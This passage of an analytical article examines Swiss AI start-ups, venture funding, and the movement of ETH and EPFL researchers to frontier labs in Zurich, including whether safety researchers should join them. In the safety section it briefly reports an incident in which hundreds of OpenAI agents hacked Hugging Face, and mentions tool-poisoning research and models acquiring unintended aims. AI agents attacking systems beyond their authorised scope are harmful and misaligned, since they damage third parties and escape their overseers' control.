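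Much of the money is foreign, especially in the later rounds. The same report puts the foreign share at 82% for rounds of 15 to 100 million dollars. Compare the Cloud's *Switzerland leads the world in share of venture capital* gives a share of 88% for rounds of 100 million or more, compared with 75% across Europe. Investors helped write the report, and they gain if more money comes into the market. Total investment in Swiss start-ups fell by 15.5% to 1.25 billion francs in the first half of 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Investment in Swiss start-ups is falling* (2026), so companies that need a large round have fewer options at home.

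Defenders of the present arrangement reply that selling a company does not have to be a loss. Alexander Brunner, a consultant who interviewed more than 70 people for a book on Swiss AI, argues in an article for the Greater Zurich Area that takeovers attract investors. One of his examples is Bezos Expeditions, the investment firm of Amazon's founder, which put money into Swiss-Mile, an ETH robotics company. The deep tech report adds that founders who sold companies abroad come back to start new ones.

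There is some evidence for this, but it consists mainly of individual careers. Three years after selling Dacuda, Ilic was running a centre meant to help new companies start. Vechev helped found at least two more companies after selling DeepCode, but he was an ETH professor throughout and might well have founded them in Zurich without the sale. Founders and early Swiss investors keep their share of the sale price, but the more a company has relied on foreign capital, the more of the proceeds go abroad.

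Sieber (2026), in *Switzerland Finances the Research*, wants Swiss pension funds to invest in the growth of these companies so that more of the returns stay in the country. Brunner puts more weight on customers and has urged large Swiss companies to buy AI from local firms as well as American ones. Pension money could help a company the size of Auterion, but it would have done little to keep DeepCode or Invariant Labs independent, because both were sold young. DeepCode had raised only about four million dollars when Snyk bought it, and Invariant was a year or two old. Brunner's proposal seems more relevant to companies like these, since a start-up with large customers at home has more reason to stay independent.

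## Does Swiss research lose when researchers join the frontier labs?

The complaint about start-ups, that Switzerland pays for research and foreigners collect the returns, also applies to people. In October 2026 the newspaper NZZ reported that American technology companies were hiring away many of the AI specialists trained at ETH and EPFL. It described this as a brain drain and, in the headline, as a modern form of mercenary service, a reference to the Swiss soldiers who once fought in foreign armies.

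Two trade magazines summarised the article and understood that term differently. Netzwoche wrote that Switzerland is losing its best minds to other countries. ICTjournal wrote more loosely, in *Les géants américains de la tech à l'assaut des talents suisses* (2026), that foreign companies benefit from skills people acquired in Switzerland. Someone who goes from ETH to Google's Zurich office fits only the second description.

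### Who bears the cost?

When a researcher leaves ETH for a company in Zurich, the university bears most of the loss, and its size depends on who leaves. A professor who leaves takes away lectures, supervision and perhaps a whole research group. Most doctoral graduates leave anyway, because there are far more of them than professorships to fill. When one joins a company, ETH loses a possible postdoctoral researcher, and Swiss companies may lose a recruit. But the graduate still lives in Zurich, pays tax there and can return to ETH or start a company.

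Switzerland loses more when a researcher moves abroad. Swiss taxpayers paid for much of the training, and another country gets the taxes, the know-how and any company the person starts. But Switzerland also gains researchers trained elsewhere. The four who opened the OpenAI and Anthropic offices all did their doctorates in other countries, which paid for their training.

Moves between companies have made the most headlines but probably harmed Swiss research the least. When OpenAI hired three people from Google DeepMind in Zurich, Google lost a strong team, but ETH lost nobody, and neither did Switzerland as long as the three stayed in the city.

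### What the figures show

Switzerland had 110.5 AI specialists per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, the most of any country compared in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and just ahead of Singapore. The figure comes from Zeki, a data company. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki searches mostly public sources for people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models, and has identified 658,000 of them outside China. About 9,980 were in Switzerland, and 44% of those had a doctorate. The count includes people outside universities, so a researcher who leaves ETH for Google's Zurich office should stay in it.

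The figure measures how many specialists were in the country, but not how many arrived or left. They could be the same 10,000 people as the year before, or 1,000 could have left while 1,000 others arrived. The ranking can't show whether Switzerland is losing people, although both its promoters and the NZZ report use it.

The AI Index also charts movement between countries and puts Switzerland's net gain in 2025 at 0.25, averaged over 12 months. If that means people per month, as seems likely, about three more specialists arrived during the year than left, which is practically zero for a country with 10,000 of them. On the same measure, the net gain of the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, so these data don't suggest that a growing number of specialists are moving there. But a net figure doesn't show how many people moved in each direction or how good they were,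 and it leaves out everyone who changed employers within Zurich.

The main source on moves from the university to companies is Andreas Krause, the head of the ETH AI Center, who told the NZZ that a large part of the Center's graduates go to big technology companies. He is in a good position to know, though concern about losing researchers also helps the case for more public money. The NZZ added that no exact figures exist.

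It is also unclear whom Krause counts as a graduate of the Center. "A large part" could be a dozen people if he meant its fellows, since the first doctoral fellow graduated only in February 2025, or hundreds if he meant the 1,500 or so affiliated doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The big technology companies also include some that are not frontier labs, such as IBM. The Center could clear up much of this by publishing a list of where its fellows went.

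Studies from other places give a rough idea of what to expect. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities go straight into industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a study that tracked careers through publication records and found that 25% of AI researchers at five leading research institutions moved to industry. The first figure is much higher partly because it covers only new PhDs. If ETH resembles the North American universities, Krause's observation is about what one would expect, and Zurich probably isn't an exception, given that Google is nearby.

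An earlier study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, first released in 2021, found that academics who worked on deep learning, and those whose papers were cited most, were more likely to leave for industry. After the move, their citations rose at first, then declined the longer they stayed. Jurowetzki and colleagues took this as a sign that knowledge was becoming private, although researchers who become managers also write fewer papers.

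### Teachers, open research and control

Losing teachers would do the most lasting damage, because ETH would train fewer specialists. The best evidence again comes from North America. Gofman and Jin studied AI professors who left universities there for companies between 2004 and 2018, and found that students from those universities later started fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the departing professors were tenured or worked on deep learning.

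There is little sign of this at ETH so far. Krause spoke of graduates, and the number of professors at the Center has grown since 2021. ETH professors can also help found companies without resigning, as Krause and Martin Vechev did. ETH is probably more likely to lose postdoctoral researchers than professors, because companies can easily pay them more than ETH does. Postdoctoral researchers often do much of the daily supervision of doctoral students.

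The second worry is that less research will be open to everyone. According to Stanford HAI, companies alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. Yet they built more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. Companies are most likely keeping more of their best work to themselves, although the paper counts are small and papers written jointly with universities are counted separately. A researcher who moves from ETH to a frontier lab today will probably publish less than one who moved to Google in 2016.

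Company money may also affect the research that does get published. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites several studies that found AI research is concentrating on a limited set of tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, papers funded by Big Tech tend to cite one another, but they also have more influence than other papers. So the research is useful but less varied.

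Swiss research as a whole doesn't look weak on these measures. Authors based in Switzerland contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, nearly as many as authors in Germany, which has about nine times the population. Some of the seven may have come from company laboratories in Zurich, which would count in the companies' favour.

Krause is most concerned about control. He told the NZZ that if the country's best minds work for American groups, control over the technology ultimately lies in the United States. He is right about where the control lies, but keeping those people at ETH would not be enough to move it to Switzerland. Control also depends on who owns the models and the computers, and a professor in Zurich has no more say over Google's products than an employee does. Keeping researchers would help only if they could build a Swiss alternative. That takes capital and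 employers, and Switzerland has no AI company comparable in size to the American groups. Raphael Tobler, the president of the Swiss Startup Association, told the NZZ that a lack of money and appetite for risk drives some AI companies to Silicon Valley. If he is right, keeping more graduates would do little unless they also had somewhere to work.

### What Zurich gets in return

Many graduates who join Google or Anthropic in Zurich would not otherwise have stayed at the university. They might have left Switzerland for London or San Francisco. The offices therefore reduce emigration even while they draw people out of academia. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but the near-zero net flow is more consistent with it than with large-scale emigration.

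The frontier labs also make it harder for Swiss AI companies to hire. Pascal Kaufmann, a Swiss AI entrepreneur, told the NZZ how hard it is to win someone over when an American group thirty metres away offers several times the salary. This is inconvenient for Kaufmann, but the person hired benefits, and Switzerland is worse off only if the Swiss company would have put the same skills to better use or kept more of the profit in the country.

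Promoters make larger claims. In KMU Magazin's *Innovationsstandort Schweiz*, Anja Fiedler argues that foreign technology companies bring capital, know-how and global networks, and start joint projects with local partners. According to SATW's *Switzerland as a centre of innovation*, she heads Switzerland Global Enterprise, which promotes the country to foreign investors, so she is describing benefits that her organisation works to bring about. Greater Zurich Area's *Greater Zurich's AI surge*, an article featuring Daniel Naeff, the ETH AI Center's head of innovation and entrepreneurship, concedes that not everyone benefits equally from foreign companies and talent, but calls turning away from innovation a far less appealing alternative. Hardly anyone proposes turning the companies away, however. Critics mostly want to know what Switzerland should ask for in return, or how it can build something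 of its own.

The companies' visible contributions to the university are modest. Besides gifts and mentoring, the large companies offer internships. An internship can give a doctoral researcher several months with more computing power than a university group could afford, and the intern returns with the experience. It also lets the company assess the researcher as a potential hire.

Some people come back, as Alexander Ilic did after his time at Magic Leap. If many researchers did the same after five years at a frontier lab, ETH would gain teachers who know how the largest models are built. So far there are only a few good examples of people returning. Anthropic's Zurich office has existed for less than two years, so it is too early to tell whether many of its researchers will.

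### Should safety researchers join?

In AI safety, the public has an interest in what happens inside the frontier labs as well as in what universities publish. Safety staff at the labs can study a model before its release, see how the company trained it and object if something looks dangerous, while outsiders usually get only the finished product. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that recent breakthroughs depend on data and computing power that universities can't get on comparable terms.

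ETH's record shows that outsiders can still do useful work. Invariant Labs' work on tool poisoning and the COMPL-AI tests didn't require a job at a frontier lab, because both examine how a product responds to the input people give it.

It is harder to tell from outside whether a model has picked up aims its makers didn't intend. A researcher may need to compare versions from different stages of training, or examine the calculations inside the model. Apertus, the Swiss open model, allows both, but it is much weaker than the best commercial models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger ones.

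Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave in an open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work doesn't slow a dangerous race enough, because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the reasoning that keeps the race going, in which each company believes it must come first because the others, or China, would be less responsible.

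Besides giving this warning, Bengio is recruiting these researchers for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to its work.

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team by then and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. METR had recently published an investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so outsiders can sometimes learn a good deal about what goes wrong inside these companies.

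Staff who stay can also have some influence. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents with their models, partly in response to such concerns. But both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

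The disagreement is mainly about how often safety staff change a company's decisions, and how much they speed up the next model by making it easier to release. Nobody has good data on either. Bengio's advice seems soundest for people whose research doesn't need inside access, as is true of much of the AI security research at ETH. When one of these researchers joins a frontier lab, the public loses research that could have continued in the open. Someone who studies deception in the newest models would lose more by staying outside, unless an organisation like METR could offer similar access. Staff at Anthropic's Zurich office who agreed with Bengio could look for a job at ETH without having to move, but it would pay far less.

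### Could Switzerland keep more of them?

ETH can't afford to keep many researchers by matching the frontier labs' pay. Raising the pay of 100 postdoctoral fellows to the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range would cost nearly 19 million francs a year, almost as much as the ETH Board allocated to the whole Swiss AI Initiative for four years. Higher pay could help to keep a few people whom the university particularly needs as teachers.

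Computing power is a more promising offer, because ETH and EPFL can share it among many researchers. The Swiss AI Initiative involves more than 800 researchers and provides 20 million hours of chip time a year, according to GGBA. Spread evenly, that is nearly three AI chips per researcher, running day and night. In practice a few large projects can use most of the time, which is how a university can train a large model. This much computing power is generous by academic standards, and might keep someone who cares more about interesting experiments than about salary.

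ICTjournal presents the initiative and Apertus as a response to the loss of talent. Through them, graduates can build a large language model in Switzerland and publish everything about it, which few frontier labs would allow. But graduates were evidently still leaving when Krause made his remark, almost three years after the initiative began.

Apertus also has limits as a route to Swiss control. Thomas Schulthess, who directs the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign without being autonomous. For example, Switzerland can decide how to run a model while depending on foreign chips. Ibrahim (2025), in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, reports that many people consider even sovereignty out of reach, despite the millions already spent. Schulthess's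 more modest goal seems achievable. It requires enough people who know how to train and check a model, which is a good reason to keep some of them in public research.

Joint appointments would let a researcher work for a company and still teach. They suit Zurich, where a professor could walk from one job to the other, and they address the loss of supervisors. But the researcher would have two employers with different rules on publication. A doctoral student needs to publish, but a frontier lab may not want the work published. ETH would have to settle in advance which projects belong to the university, and should probably keep students off the rest.

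Easier residence rules would help only with emigration, since many of the graduates who stayed would presumably take jobs at Google. Most citizens of EU countries can already stay and work in Switzerland under the free movement agreement, so a change would mainly benefit graduates from further away, such as India or the United States. It would be cheap, and it would stop the country from training people and then sending them home.
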